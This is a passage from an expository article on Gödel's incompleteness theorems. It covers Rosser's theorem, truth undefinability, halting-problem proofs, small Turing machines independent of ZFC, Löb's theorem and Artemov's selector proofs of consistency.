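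- Suppose that T proves ¬R_T, and let p code a proof. None of the numbers 0, 1, …, p codes a proof of R_T, and Q proves this too. Q also proves that every number y satisfies y ≤ p or p ≤ y. So Q proves that any y coding a proof of R_T satisfies p ≤ y, and p codes a proof of the negation. Q therefore proves ¬Prov*_T(⌜R_T⌝). By the equivalence, T proves R_T, which again contradicts its consistency.

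The argument that T does not refute G_T needed a stronger assumption because T can prove ¬Prf_T(0, ⌜G_T⌝), ¬Prf_T(1, ⌜G_T⌝) and so on without proving that no number codes a proof of G_T. For R_T, checking the numbers up to p is enough. *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version* (2014) notes that the results of these finitely many checks can be joined by "and" into a single sentence, which would be impossible with infinitely many.

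### The truth of G_T

If T is consistent, G_T is true. T does not prove G_T, so ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝) is true. Q proves that this sentence is equivalent to G_T, and everything Q proves is true, so G_T is true too. A second argument uses the fact that G_T is a Π1 sentence. If G_T were false, some number would code a proof of it, and Q would therefore refute G_T. But if T is consistent, no number codes such a proof.

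If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G_T, so G_T is false. G_T is therefore true exactly when T is consistent. The argument above establishes the conditional "if T is consistent, then G_T". PA can also prove this conditional, and so can T if it contains PA. To know that G_T itself is true, a mathematician must also know that T is consistent. People often leave out this requirement when they describe G_T as a truth that T cannot prove but a human can see. J. R. Lucas relies on that description in arguing that minds surpass machines.

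Most mathematicians have good reason to believe that PA is consistent, because its axioms appear to be true of the natural numbers. For an arbitrary theory, consistency can be very hard to determine. PA proves a sentence A exactly when the theory PA + ¬A is inconsistent. A program that could decide whether any given theory is consistent could therefore decide what PA proves, and no program can do that if PA is consistent.

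Experts have also been wrong about consistency. In 1932, Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system of logic that Church had devised. Kleene and Rosser later proved the system inconsistent.

### Whether G_T refers to itself

G_T is a statement about numbers, and the diagonal lemma shows only that T proves it equivalent to ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝). Popular accounts often describe G_T as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable. This description is useful for remembering the construction, but it is misleading because equivalent sentences have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. For example, T proves both 0 = 0 and Prov_T(⌜0 = 0⌝), so it proves that they are equivalent, but 0 = 0 does not mean that 0 = 0 is provable.

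The loose description also suggests a bad argument: the sentence says that it is unprovable, it is unprovable, and therefore it is true. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, show that this is invalid if "says" only means that T proves the equivalence. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) gives a simple counterexample. It proves ¬(0 = 1), and it also proves that 0 = 1 is provable in it, because it proves that it is inconsistent. It therefore proves

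0 = 1 ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝),

since it refutes both sides. So in this loose sense 0 = 1 says of itself that it is unprovable. If PA is consistent, 0 = 1 is indeed unprovable in the theory, but it is still false.

More generally, Lajevardi and Salehi prove that all the sentences a theory proves equivalent to their own unprovability are true if and only if the theory is sound. If the theory has a false theorem F, then "F and G_T" is false, and the theory still proves it equivalent to its own unprovability. (Their proof assumes that the provability predicate has some standard properties, which it has when T contains PA.)

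Gödel gave the bad argument in the informal introduction to his 1931 paper, and early editions of two standard logic textbooks repeated it. His theorem does not depend on it. The objection also does not apply to the sentence that the diagonal lemma produces, because Q proves the equivalence in that case and Q is sound. In the rest of the debate, G_T refers to this sentence.

### Truth is not definable in arithmetic

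The diagonal lemma also shows that no arithmetical formula can define truth. Suppose that some formula Tr(x) were true of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. Applying the lemma to ¬Tr(x) would give a sentence L such that Q proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). Everything Q proves is true, so by our assumption about Tr, L would be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction.

This is the logician Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem. Gödel had found a version of it in 1930 and first inferred incompleteness from it, because provability in a theory, unlike truth, is definable. That argument does not produce an example of an undecidable sentence. It also relies on the notion of truth, which some members of the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers around Gödel, regarded as suspect or even meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Gödel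 worked out a proof that mentions only ω-consistency.

Truth is definable for some restricted classes of sentences. A Σ1 sentence is true exactly when Q proves it, so Prov_Q(x) defines truth for Σ1 sentences. The argument above does not rule this out, because applying the lemma to ¬Prov_Q(x) gives G_Q, a Π1 sentence that is true but not provable in Q. The richer language of set theory can define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but not for its own sentences.

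### A proof from the halting problem

Another proof of incompleteness starts from Turing's result that no program can decide whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program C that takes the code e of a program, uses H to find out whether program e stops on input e, and then runs forever if program e stops, or stops if program e runs forever. If c is the code of C, then C stops on input c exactly if it does not, which is a contradiction.

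Let Halt(e, n) be the Σ1 sentence meaning that some number codes a record of program e running on input n until it stops. Suppose a 1-consistent theory T containing Q were complete. To find out whether program e stops on input n, one could list T's theorems until either Halt(e, n) or its negation appeared. If the program stops, Q proves Halt(e, n), so T, being consistent, does not prove the negation. If the program runs forever, Halt(e, n) is a false Σ1 sentence, so T does not prove it. Either way the answer would be correct, and this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so T is incomplete.

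One can also extract a particular undecidable sentence. Let P be a program that takes a number e, searches through all proofs in T, and stops if it finds a proof of ¬Halt(e, e). Let p be the code of P. Then P stops on input p exactly if T proves ¬Halt(p, p), the formal statement that P does not stop on input p. If P did stop, Q would prove Halt(p, p) by checking the record of the run, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, P runs forever on input p, and T does not prove that it does. Like G_T, the sentence ¬Halt(p, p) is true exactly when T does not prove it, but its construction runs a program on its own code instead of applying a formula to its own code.

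Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, derives Rosser's stronger theorem from facts about programs as well. One way is to use a program that takes a number e and searches T for a proof or a refutation of the sentence "program e outputs 0 on input e". It outputs 1 if it finds a proof first, and 0 if it finds a refutation first. Let r be the program's code, and consider the sentence "program r outputs 0 on input r". If the program finds a proof of this sentence, it outputs 1. Q proves this, and T then also refutes the sentence, provided that the formula for "outputs" rules out a second output as Δ does. If the program finds a refutation, it outputs 0, and T then also proves the sentence. So if T is consistent, the program never finds either, and the sentence is undecidable in T.

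Emil Post had reached abstract versions of the incompleteness results, apparently by 1922, also by analyzing what mechanical procedures can do. He was not satisfied with that analysis, left the work unpublished, and described it only in 1941.

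## Which theories the first theorem applies to

The construction of G_T for PA carries over to ZFC with a new test for axioms and an added symbol number for the sign ∈ ("is a member of"). The rest of the coding stays the same. In a common formulation, ZFC has seven individual axioms and two infinite families of axioms. A program can recognize members of these families the same way it recognizes PA's induction axioms.

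The resulting sentences, G_PA and G_ZFC, are both statements of arithmetic, but G_PA is about proofs in PA and G_ZFC is about proofs in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that they are equivalent. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and therefore proves G_PA. If it also proved G_PA ↔ G_ZFC, it would prove G_ZFC, which the first theorem rules out.

ZFC's language has no symbols for addition or multiplication, so ZFC can prove an arithmetical sentence only as translated into the language of set theory. To construct a Gödel sentence for ZFC, we therefore apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "ZFC does not prove the translation of the sentence with code x".

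### Numbers as sets

An interpretation of one theory in another is a translation that turns theorems into theorems. To interpret PA in ZFC, one defines the natural numbers and their operations in terms of sets:

- 0 is the empty set ∅.
- Sx is x ∪ {x}, the set that contains x and all the members of x.
- The set of natural numbers, ω, is the smallest set that contains ∅ and also contains x ∪ {x} whenever it contains x. ZFC's axiom of infinity guarantees that such a set exists.
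- x + y = z means that some function f, defined on the numbers up to y, has f(0) = x, f(Si) = S(f(i)) for every i < y, and f(y) = z. Multiplication is similar, with repeated addition of x.

In set theory, "for every number x" becomes "for every x in ω". The function f replaces Gödel's beta function, which arithmetic uses to encode lists as numbers, because a set can store a list directly.

ZFC proves the translation of each axiom of PA. Axiom 1, that 0 is not a successor, holds because x is a member of x ∪ {x}, which is therefore not empty. For axiom 2, that different numbers have different successors, suppose that x ∪ {x} = y ∪ {y} for different x and y. Then x is a member of y and y is a member of x, which ZFC's axiom of regularity rules out. For induction, suppose that 0 has some property and that Sx has it whenever x does. The set of members of ω with the property contains ∅, and contains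 x ∪ {x} whenever it contains x. Since ω is the smallest such set, every natural number has the property. The other axioms follow from the definitions of addition and multiplication.

An interpretation of PA in ZFC turns any proof of a contradiction in PA into a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so if ZFC is consistent, PA is too. Interpretations need not preserve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors, which can be interpreted in arithmetic even though it is about people.

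Let T be any consistent formal theory that interprets Q, and let S be the set of arithmetical sentences whose translations T proves. S is consistent, it contains the theorems of Q and all logical consequences of its own members, and a program can list it. If S is the set of theorems of a formal theory, Rosser's argument gives a sentence that this theory neither proves nor refutes, so T neither proves nor refutes the sentence's translation. It remains to show that a set of theorems that a program can list always has axioms that a program can check.

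### Craig's theorem

This step follows from Craig's theorem. The earlier trick of replacing a sentence A with "if n = n, then A" proves the theorem only for languages with a name for each number, but Craig's method of repeating the sentence works in any language.

Suppose a program prints the theorems of a theory in the order A₁, A₂, A₃, …. Let Bₙ be the sentence Aₙ ∧ Aₙ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ, with n copies of Aₙ, and take B₁, B₂, B₃, … as axioms. Since Bₙ and Aₙ are logically equivalent, the new axioms give the same theorems.

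A program can also check whether a given sentence B is one of these axioms. Suppose B has k symbols. Each Bₙ has at least n symbols, so if B is an axiom, it is one of B₁, …, Bₖ. The checker runs the original program until it has printed k sentences, writes out B₁, …, Bₖ, and compares each with B. This always finishes, because every theory has infinitely many theorems.

The first theorem applies to more than textbook theories. It covers any program that prints sentences, by whatever method, as long as the logical consequences of its output are consistent and include the axioms of Q.

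### The conditions, and theories that escape

The theorem, with Rosser's improvement, says that a theory is incomplete if it meets three conditions:

- A program can check whether a given sentence is an axiom. By Craig's theorem, it is enough that a program can list the theorems.
- The theory is consistent.
- The theory interprets Q.

It does not matter whether the theory is sound. The requirement about Q is also slightly stronger than necessary, because the proof uses only the elementary facts about particular numbers from which Q derives its calculations. Dropping any of the conditions entirely, however, lets in complete theories. Assuming that PA and ZFC are consistent, the cases are:

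| Theory | Checkable axioms | Consistent | Interprets Q | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA, ZFC | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Natural numbers with addition only | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Real numbers with addition and multiplication | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Euclidean geometry | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All true sentences of arithmetic | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Q with the axiom 0 = S0 | yes | no | yes | yes, since it proves everything |

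**Addition only.** Presburger's procedure settles a sentence by removing "for every" and "there is" one at a time. For example, it can replace "there is an even number between x and z" with the equivalent "x + 2 < z, or x + 2 = z and x is odd", which involves only comparisons and a remainder on division by 2. Once all these phrases are gone, calculation settles the sentence.

Multiplication is not definable in this language, because if it were, the property of being a square would be definable too. Any property definable with addition alone eventually repeats with a fixed period, as evenness does, but being a square does not, because the gaps between squares keep growing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of the positive integers with only multiplication is also complete. Incompleteness arises when a theory can handle both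 addition and multiplication.

**Real numbers.** Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication is complete, and that a program can decide every sentence in it. Again, one can remove the searches. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c, the condition from school algebra.

The first theorem does not apply to this theory, even though the natural numbers are among the real numbers, because no formula in its language defines the set of natural numbers. Every set of real numbers that the language can define consists of finitely many points and intervals, and the set of natural numbers does not. Adding the sine function to the language would change this, because x is an integer exactly if sin(πx) = 0, and we can define π as the smallest positive number whose sine is 0. No formal theory could then prove all the true sentences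 of the larger language and no false ones.

Tarski proved the same for elementary Euclidean geometry, whose variables stand for points. Coordinates translate a statement about points into a statement about pairs of real numbers. The theory can express "the three medians of a triangle meet in one point". For each n it can also describe polygons with n sides, but it cannot express "for every n".

The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, and it includes the axioms of Q. If a program could list these sentences, then by Craig's theorem they would be the theorems of a formal theory that meets all the conditions of the first theorem. That theory would be complete, which the first theorem rules out. So no program can list the true sentences of arithmetic. This is stronger than saying that no program can decide whether a given sentence is true.

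### Adding the undecided sentence

If T contains Q and is 1-consistent, adding G_T as an axiom gives a new theory, T₁, that proves G_T in one line. This does not make G_T false, because G_T is only about proofs in T. The test for axioms of T₁ accepts one more sentence than the test for T, so Prov_T₁ is a different formula from Prov_T, and the diagonal lemma produces a new sentence, G_T₁.

T₁ is still 1-consistent, so it does not decide this sentence. If T₁ proved a false Σ1 sentence S, then T would prove "¬G_T or S". Since G_T is a true Π1 sentence, "¬G_T or S" is equivalent to a false Σ1 sentence, which T does not prove because T is 1-consistent.

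The theory T + ¬G_T is also consistent, because T does not prove G_T. It proves a false sentence, but its consistency is enough to make its Rosser sentence undecidable. Likewise, if T is consistent, so are T + R_T and T + ¬R_T. Each has its own Rosser sentence, and adding that sentence or its negation gives four consistent theories, then eight, and so on, none of them complete.

T can be extended to a consistent, complete theory by going through the sentences of its language in order and adding each one that is consistent with T and everything added so far. Any sentence left out contradicts what is already there, so its negation follows. No program can carry out this procedure, because each step requires knowing whether a theory is consistent, and no program can decide that in general. No other program could list the extended theory either, since that theory would then be complete and meet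 the first theorem's conditions, which the theorem rules out.

Logicians therefore call theories like Q and PA essentially incomplete, which means that all their consistent formal extensions are incomplete too.

### Small machines that ZFC cannot settle

The undecidable sentence for ZFC can be a statement about one small program. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and is always in one of finitely many states. For each state and symbol, an instruction specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state, or makes the machine halt. If the tape starts blank, the number of states is a good measure of the program's size, because none of its complexity can be in the input.

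Suppose a machine M goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. M runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that M runs forever, because it would then prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. If ZFC is also 1-consistent, it does not prove that M halts, because "M halts" is then a false Σ1 sentence.

Logicians had long known that such machines exist, but not how small they could be. Yedidia (2015), in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, constructed one with 340,943 states that ZFC cannot settle. In 2016 Yedidia and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reduced this to about 7,900. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, explains the three ideas behind this machine:

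- It does not search for contradictions in ZFC. It tests a statement about certain graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman had devised, which is easier to program than logic and set theory.
- About 4,000 of its states form an interpreter. The rest write a program on the tape, which the interpreter then runs. This cut the number of states by roughly a factor of ten.
- An instruction in a large machine has to name one of thousands of possible next states, so it carries a lot of information. The machine uses this information to store its program, which saved up to another factor of five.

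This required a stronger assumption: the machine runs forever if a theory called SRP is consistent. SRP is stronger than ZFC because it includes large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove they exist. If the machine halted, that would show that SRP is inconsistent, but not necessarily that ZFC is. According to BusyBeaverWiki's history of these machines, *Logical independence*, Friedman has also not published a proof of the result that the construction relies on.

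Stefan O'Rear removed this dependence in the same month with a machine that searches for contradictions in set theory directly. The record then fell as follows:

| Date | States | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 1,919, then 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| July–August 2024 | 643, then 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| July–August 2025 | 588, 549, then 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
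| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 215-state machine still held the record in early November 2026. Mira and Glazer used ChatGPT to find their machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a computer-checked proof, using only Peano arithmetic, that the 215-state machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

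Interpretations also help to keep these machines small. O'Rear's and Wade's machines test a weaker theory than ZFC, without the axioms of choice and regularity. Ligocki and House explain why this makes no difference to the result. The weaker theory can define the sets built from the empty set by repeatedly forming sets of those already built. If "every set" means "every set of this kind", it can prove all the axioms of ZF, which is ZFC without choice. ZF can interpret ZFC by considering only the constructible sets, a class that Gödel defined. Any contradiction in ZFC therefore translates into a contradiction in the weaker theory.

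Changing the axioms changes the theory that a machine tests. In February 2026 Matthew House replaced the set-theoretic axioms in Wade's 432-state machine with a family of axioms that interprets PA, which gave a 372-state machine that halts exactly if PA is inconsistent. House also extended Wade's machine to a theory with large cardinals, using 493 states. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine for New Foundations, a set theory that Quine proposed. ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that this machine never halts, so the machine does not set a new record for ZFC.

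These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(215) is some particular number b. It could then also prove, by calculation, that the 215-state machine is still running after b steps, and therefore that it never halts. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215).

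The largest known value is BB(5) = 47,176,870, and proving it required analyzing 181,385,789 machines, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). The first value that ZFC cannot determine is therefore somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot determine BB(20) and that PA cannot determine BB(10).

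## Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency, and what that rules out

If T is consistent and contains Q, T does not prove G_T. The argument concerns only proofs and calculations, which arithmetic can express through Gödel numbers. One can therefore formalize the argument in T itself if T contains slightly more arithmetic than Q. The second incompleteness theorem follows.

Let Con(T) abbreviate ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝), which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T refutes 0 = 1, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so Con(T) is true exactly when T is consistent. Formalizing the argument about G_T gives a proof in T of Con(T) → G_T. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G_T by modus ponens and so be inconsistent. Therefore a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

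### Three conditions on provability

Gödel only outlined this formalization in 1931. The first detailed proof, mainly the work of Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays, appeared in 1939 and covered a single theory. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a short list of conditions on the provability predicate that are enough for the proof in general. Write □A for Prov_T(⌜A⌝). In Cheng's numbering, the conditions are that, for all sentences A and B:

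- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because Q can verify any particular proof by calculation. D2 requires T to prove that provability respects modus ponens, meaning that a proof of A → B and a proof of A can always be joined, with B added as a last line, to give a proof of B. D3 is the formal version of D1. It requires T to prove that whenever some number codes a proof of A, some number also codes a proof that A is provable. Establishing D2 and D3 takes induction on the length of proofs and calculations. Q has no induction, and D3 in particular may fail for it, as Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. PA satisfies all three conditions, and so does the weaker theory that has induction only for Σ1 formulas.

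Here is the derivation of Con(T) → G, where G is G_T:

1. T proves G → ¬□G, by the diagonal lemma. Since T refutes 0 = 1, it also proves G → (□G → 0 = 1).
2. T proves □(G → (□G → 0 = 1)), by D1.
3. T proves □G → □(□G → 0 = 1), by D2.
4. T proves □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)), by D2 again.
5. T proves □G → □□G, by D3.
6. T proves □G → □(0 = 1), from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, which is line 6 turned around, and therefore Con(T) → G.

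The converse, that T proves G_T → Con(T), is easier. T proves 0 = 1 → G_T, because anything follows from a falsehood. By D1 and D2, T then proves □(0 = 1) → □G_T. The contrapositive is ¬□G_T → Con(T), and G_T is equivalent to ¬□G_T in T, so the converse follows. G_T and Con(T) are therefore equivalent in T. If T is 1-consistent, Con(T) is undecidable in T, like G_T, because ¬Con(T) is then a false Σ1 sentence, which T cannot prove.

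### What a consistency proof was supposed to achieve

A proof of Con(T) in T would give little reason to trust T, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that anyone who doubted a theory would hardly be reassured "just because it vouched for itself".

Hilbert's more useful goal was to justify strong theories by weak ones. Suppose ZFC proves a Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. If the sentence were false, Q would refute it, so ZFC would refute it too and would be inconsistent. A proof in a weak theory that ZFC is consistent would therefore show that all of ZFC's Π1 theorems are true, even to someone who considers infinite sets a fiction.

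The second theorem blocks this plan because if T does not prove Con(T), no part of T proves it either. If PA can formalize all finitary reasoning, as most logicians believe, there is no finitary proof that PA is consistent, and none that ZFC is, because Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA). A proof of Con(PA) must use something that PA lacks, as Gentzen's does, but the theory used for the proof need not prove everything that PA proves.

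The theorem can also show that one theory is stronger than another. PA proves the consistency of the theory that restricts induction to Σ1 formulas, so that theory cannot prove everything PA proves, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) explains. PA also proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. If PA is consistent, no finite set of its axioms implies all the others, because such a set would prove everything PA proves, including its own consistency.

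### Löb's theorem

The sentence □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. If T proves A, it also proves □A → A, by logic alone. Löb showed the converse, that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

This follows quickly from the second theorem. Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T + ¬A proves ¬□A, the formal statement that T does not prove A. T proves that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬A, so T + ¬A proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, T + ¬A is inconsistent, so T proves A.

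The second theorem is also a special case of Löb's theorem. If A is 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to Con(T), and Löb's theorem implies that T proves Con(T) only if T proves 0 = 1.

Most mathematicians would agree that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture. The sentences □A → A, where □A means "T proves A", form a reflection principle for T, and T proves only the instances for which it also proves A.

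Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H such that T proves H ↔ □H, and Henkin asked whether T proves H. Loosely speaking, H is the opposite of G_T, because H is true exactly if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, T does prove H, because T proves □H → H. But Georg Kreisel had already pointed out that the answer depends on how one expresses provability, and the same is true of the second incompleteness theorem.

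### Other ways to express consistency

The first theorem states only that some sentence is undecidable, whatever it means. The second theorem matters because the particular sentence it concerns expresses consistency. Some formulas are true of exactly the theorems of T, just as Prov_T is, but T proves the "consistency" sentences built from them.

A simple example is the formula "x is the code of a theorem of T, and x is not ⌜0 = 1⌝". If T is consistent, the added condition excludes nothing. With this formula in place of Prov_T, the sentence "0 = 1 is not provable" is trivial. But the formula violates D2, the condition that provability respects modus ponens. T proves that, in the new sense, 0 = 0 is provable and 0 = 1 is not. If T also proved D2 for this formula, it would prove that 0 = 0 → 0 = 1 is not provable in the new sense. T proves that this is equivalent to Con(T), so it would prove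 Con(T).

Rosser's predicate Prov*_T, which disregards a proof if the negation has one with an equal or smaller code, has the same effect. Let p code a proof of ¬(0 = 1). A proof of 0 = 1 then counts only if its code is smaller than p. If T is consistent, Q proves that none of the finitely many numbers below p codes a proof of 0 = 1, so T proves ¬Prov*_T(⌜0 = 1⌝). This sentence would be true even if T were inconsistent, provided every proof of 0 = 1 had a code larger than p. Every Rosser predicate violates D2 or D3, according to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), but Toshiyasu Arai constructed one that satisfies D2 and another that satisfies D3.

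In 1960 Solomon Feferman got a similar result by leaving the definition of a proof alone and changing only the description of the axioms. Consider this description:

x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA with codes up to x are consistent together.

We can describe the axioms of PA by a formula that is true of x when x is the code of an axiom of PA and the axioms with codes up to x are consistent. If PA is consistent, this formula is true of exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can prove that no contradiction follows from the axioms that fit the description. Suppose a contradiction did follow, and let a be the largest code of an axiom in its proof. Since a fits the description, the axioms with codes up to a are consistent. Those include every axiom in the proof, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

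This argument does not establish whether PA is consistent, because the description leaves out any axiom that would cause an inconsistency. Feferman also showed that such cases can be excluded by requiring a Σ1 formula that describes the axioms correctly. The second theorem then holds for the resulting consistency sentence. This requirement is natural because a finite calculation can confirm a Σ1 formula whenever it is true of a number. The description above does not meet it, since confirming that a set of axioms is consistent means ruling out infinitely many possible proofs.

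The theorem also requires a theory to include enough arithmetic. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) constructs theories that prove their own consistency but are too weak for the usual proof of the theorem.

### A consistent theory that proves itself inconsistent

If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA), which refutes its own Gödel sentence. This theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but for each particular number n it also proves, by calculation, that n does not code such a proof. It is therefore not ω-consistent.

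Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent theory has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms are true. This is the completeness theorem, which concerns the rules of logic, not the completeness of a theory. So PA + ¬Con(PA) has a model M. M contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also an element d, larger than all of these, that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Logicians call a model of arithmetic with such extra elements non-standard.

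M has many non-standard elements besides d. PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so below d there are d − 1, d − 2 and so on without end, all larger than every natural number. M therefore has no smallest non-standard element. But PA proves by induction that if any number satisfies a formula, there is a smallest number that does. So no formula of arithmetic can be true in M of exactly the non-standard elements, or of exactly the natural numbers.

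For each finite set of its axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent, so each of these consistency statements holds in M. The "proof" that d codes must therefore use an "axiom" whose code is larger than every natural number.

The existence of non-standard models does not depend on the incompleteness theorems. To construct one, we can add to PA a new constant symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough natural number satisfies those finitely many. So the extended theory is consistent if PA is, and in any model of it, c stands for a non-standard element. The same construction works with all the true sentences of arithmetic in place of PA.

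### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that logicians have drawn the wrong conclusion from the second theorem. He holds that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent, and that PA can prove the weaker claim. Artemov (2024) presents the proof in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, which the *Journal of Logic and Computation* published in 2025. Artemov (2026) surveys the later work in *Provability of Consistency*.

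Actual proofs are finite, and their codes are natural numbers. Let Con_n be the sentence ¬Prf_PA(n, ⌜0 = 1⌝), which means that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. According to Artemov, PA is consistent if Con_0, Con_1, Con_2 and so on are all true. Each of these sentences is true in every model of PA, including M. But Con(PA) is false in M because its ∀x applies to every element of a model, so it also rules out non-standard "proofs" such as d.

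Artemov therefore needs a definition of what it means to prove an infinite series of sentences. A selector proof in PA has two parts:

- a program s, the selector, that takes a number n and outputs a PA proof of the nth sentence;
- a proof in PA that s succeeds for every n.

Mathematicians already prove infinitely many theorems at once by giving a recipe for proving each one. For example, every sentence of the form A → ¬¬A is a theorem of PA, and the usual proof works for any A. Another example is complete induction, which lets one assume a statement for all smaller numbers when proving it for a given number. One proves this principle for each formula by applying ordinary induction to a slightly different formula.

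For consistency, the selector must produce a PA proof of Con_n for each n. If n does not code a proof in PA, PA can prove Con_n by calculation. If n codes a proof D, the obvious argument that D does not prove 0 = 1 is that the axioms are true, the rules lead from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot express this argument for all proofs at once because it cannot define arithmetical truth. But it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, measured by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. There is a separate formula for each level, Tr_1, Tr_2, Tr_3 and so on, and each builds on the one before. For example, "There is an x with B(x)" is true at one level if, for some number m, B(m) is true at the level below.

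The selector uses these partial truth definitions as follows:

1. It finds a level k that is high enough for every formula in D.
2. It writes out a PA proof that all the axioms in D are true according to Tr_k, that the rules of inference preserve this property, and therefore that every line of D has it.
3. It adds a PA proof that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_k.
4. It concludes that D does not end in 0 = 1.

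Each step is mechanical, and PA can prove that the program always succeeds. PA therefore proves that, for every x, there is a PA proof that x does not code a contradiction. But it cannot conclude from this that no x codes a contradiction, because that would require the principle that whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this principle only for sentences that are already its theorems.

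### A contrived selector

A much simpler program also meets the definition. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If not, it outputs the calculation showing that n does not code such a proof. If so, it outputs the proof of 0 = 1, followed by a derivation of Con_n, since everything follows from 0 = 1. PA easily proves that this program always outputs a proof of Con_n.

The same construction works for any theory with enough arithmetic, even an inconsistent one, so the existence of a selector proof is not by itself evidence of consistency. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) would prove its own consistency in Artemov's sense, although it also proves ¬Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)).

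Artemov recognizes this problem and adds the requirement that the selector come from a genuine mathematical argument that the proof D does not end in a contradiction. The contrived program fails because it would produce a proof of Con_n even if n did code a contradiction. No formal test decides whether a selector meets this requirement. Artemov replies that the usual view also depends on informal judgment, since logicians have to dismiss Rosser's "consistency" sentence as not really expressing consistency. That is a fair reply, although the usual view can make much of that judgment formally, using Feferman's condition on the axioms and D1–D3.

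Grobner gives a more precise requirement. The selector must collect the finitely many axioms that D uses, take a proof in the theory that these axioms are consistent, and infer that D is not a proof of 0 = 1. He shows that PA, ZF, and formal theories that extend them in the same language have selector proofs of this kind. But his theorem does not assume that the theory is consistent. For example, PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 proves that any finite set of its axioms is consistent, because it proves everything. So the requirement excludes the crudest trick but does not distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones.

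### What the second theorem still excludes

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, considers properties F(x) that a program can check for any given number x. For these, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

First, suppose PA proves this conditional. A selector can check whether F(n) is true and, if it is, output the calculation. If F(n) is false, the conditional implies that PA is inconsistent, so the selector can search for a contradiction in PA and derive F(n) from it. PA proves that one of these methods always succeeds. Conversely, suppose PA has a selector proof. If F(n) were false for some n, PA would refute F(n) by calculation, but the selector would also produce a proof of F(n), so PA would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves the conditional.

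Let F(x) mean that x does not code a contradiction in some theory W. PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W), as Aleksandar Ignjatović had noted earlier. If W is PA itself, the conditional is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which PA proves trivially.

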